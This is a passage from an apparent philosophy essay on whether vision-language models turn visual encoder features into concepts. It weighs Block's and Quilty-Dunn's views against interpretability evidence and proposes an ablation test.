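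### One representation or two

If a language model uses an encoder's dog feature to conclude that the animal shouldn't have chocolate, then something in the system is working as a concept by Block's definition. It might be the encoder's feature, which has acquired a new role, or a further representation that the language model forms from that feature.

In Block's argument about Berkeley's triangle, a signal he calls the C feature controls whether the system ignores the triangle's equal sides. The signal is 1 for a concept and 0 for a percept. Block tentatively suggests that it is part of the representation's format, in which case the percept and the concept are two different items.

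In the models that Veikherman and colleagues studied, the question plays the role of the C feature. To answer "Are two of the sides equal?", the language model must use a detail that it can ignore when answering "Is this a triangle?" The picture comes before the question, and each position can draw only on earlier ones, so the vectors for the picture are the same in both cases. If the question counted as part of the vectors' format, the picture would become a new representation with every question. By the same reasoning, the word "dog" would be a new representation in every argument that contained it, and nobody could use the same concept twice. Block's suggestion therefore needs a more stable marker, such as a signal that accompanies every representation the system is reasoning with. A network might contain such a marker, but a language model's ability to use visual features in different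 ways doesn't show that it has one.

Researchers could look for a direction that represents dogs in the visual tokens, then remove it from those tokens and from the vectors for the word "dog". If this made the model worse at answering both questions about pictures of dogs and purely written questions about dogs, the model would seem to use one representation for both. If it made only the answers about pictures worse, the model would probably have separate representations for pictures and text.

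The existing evidence is mixed. Veikherman and colleagues used a probe that converts visual tokens into rankings of words, and words for the correct colour tend to rank above the alternatives. This suggests that visual and verbal representations overlap, but the failure to use visual representations for text suggests that they are also partly separate. If they turned out to be the same, Beck's later account would allow the shared capacity to belong to both perception and cognition.

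In the main models that Fu and colleagues tested, connecting the encoder to a language model left the encoder's weights unchanged. If a representation's role makes it a concept, a feature could therefore become a concept, or part of one, without changing. On Quilty-Dunn's stored-symbol view, it couldn't, because being a concept depends on the representation's format. The attached language model is something like the memory chip in his example, which lets animals reason with a symbol they already had.

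However, the chip is supposed to work immediately, while a projector has to learn from many pictures and captions how to convert the encoder's vectors. That training may create the symbol instead of giving access to one the encoder already had. The less training a projector needs, and the simpler the conversion it learns, the more plausible it is that the encoder already had something in the right format.

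A defender of the stored-symbol view would also care more about the results of Lepori and colleagues than about wrong answers. A single direction for "same" that applies to any pair of objects behaves rather like a predicate. The failure with random vectors counts against this description, because an operation on symbols usually doesn't depend on what the symbols are made of. But the defender can explain a wrong answer as a failure to retrieve a symbol the model has, as when a model answers "green" although its visual tokens contain evidence that a traffic light is red.

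Block can say something similar about the traffic light. The model may have a concept of red that it uses on other occasions, even though this representation of red did not work as a concept. He and Quilty-Dunn would disagree more sharply about an encoder with nothing attached to it. Evidence about its format could persuade Quilty-Dunn that it contains concepts, but Block would first want to see its features used in reasoning or decisions.
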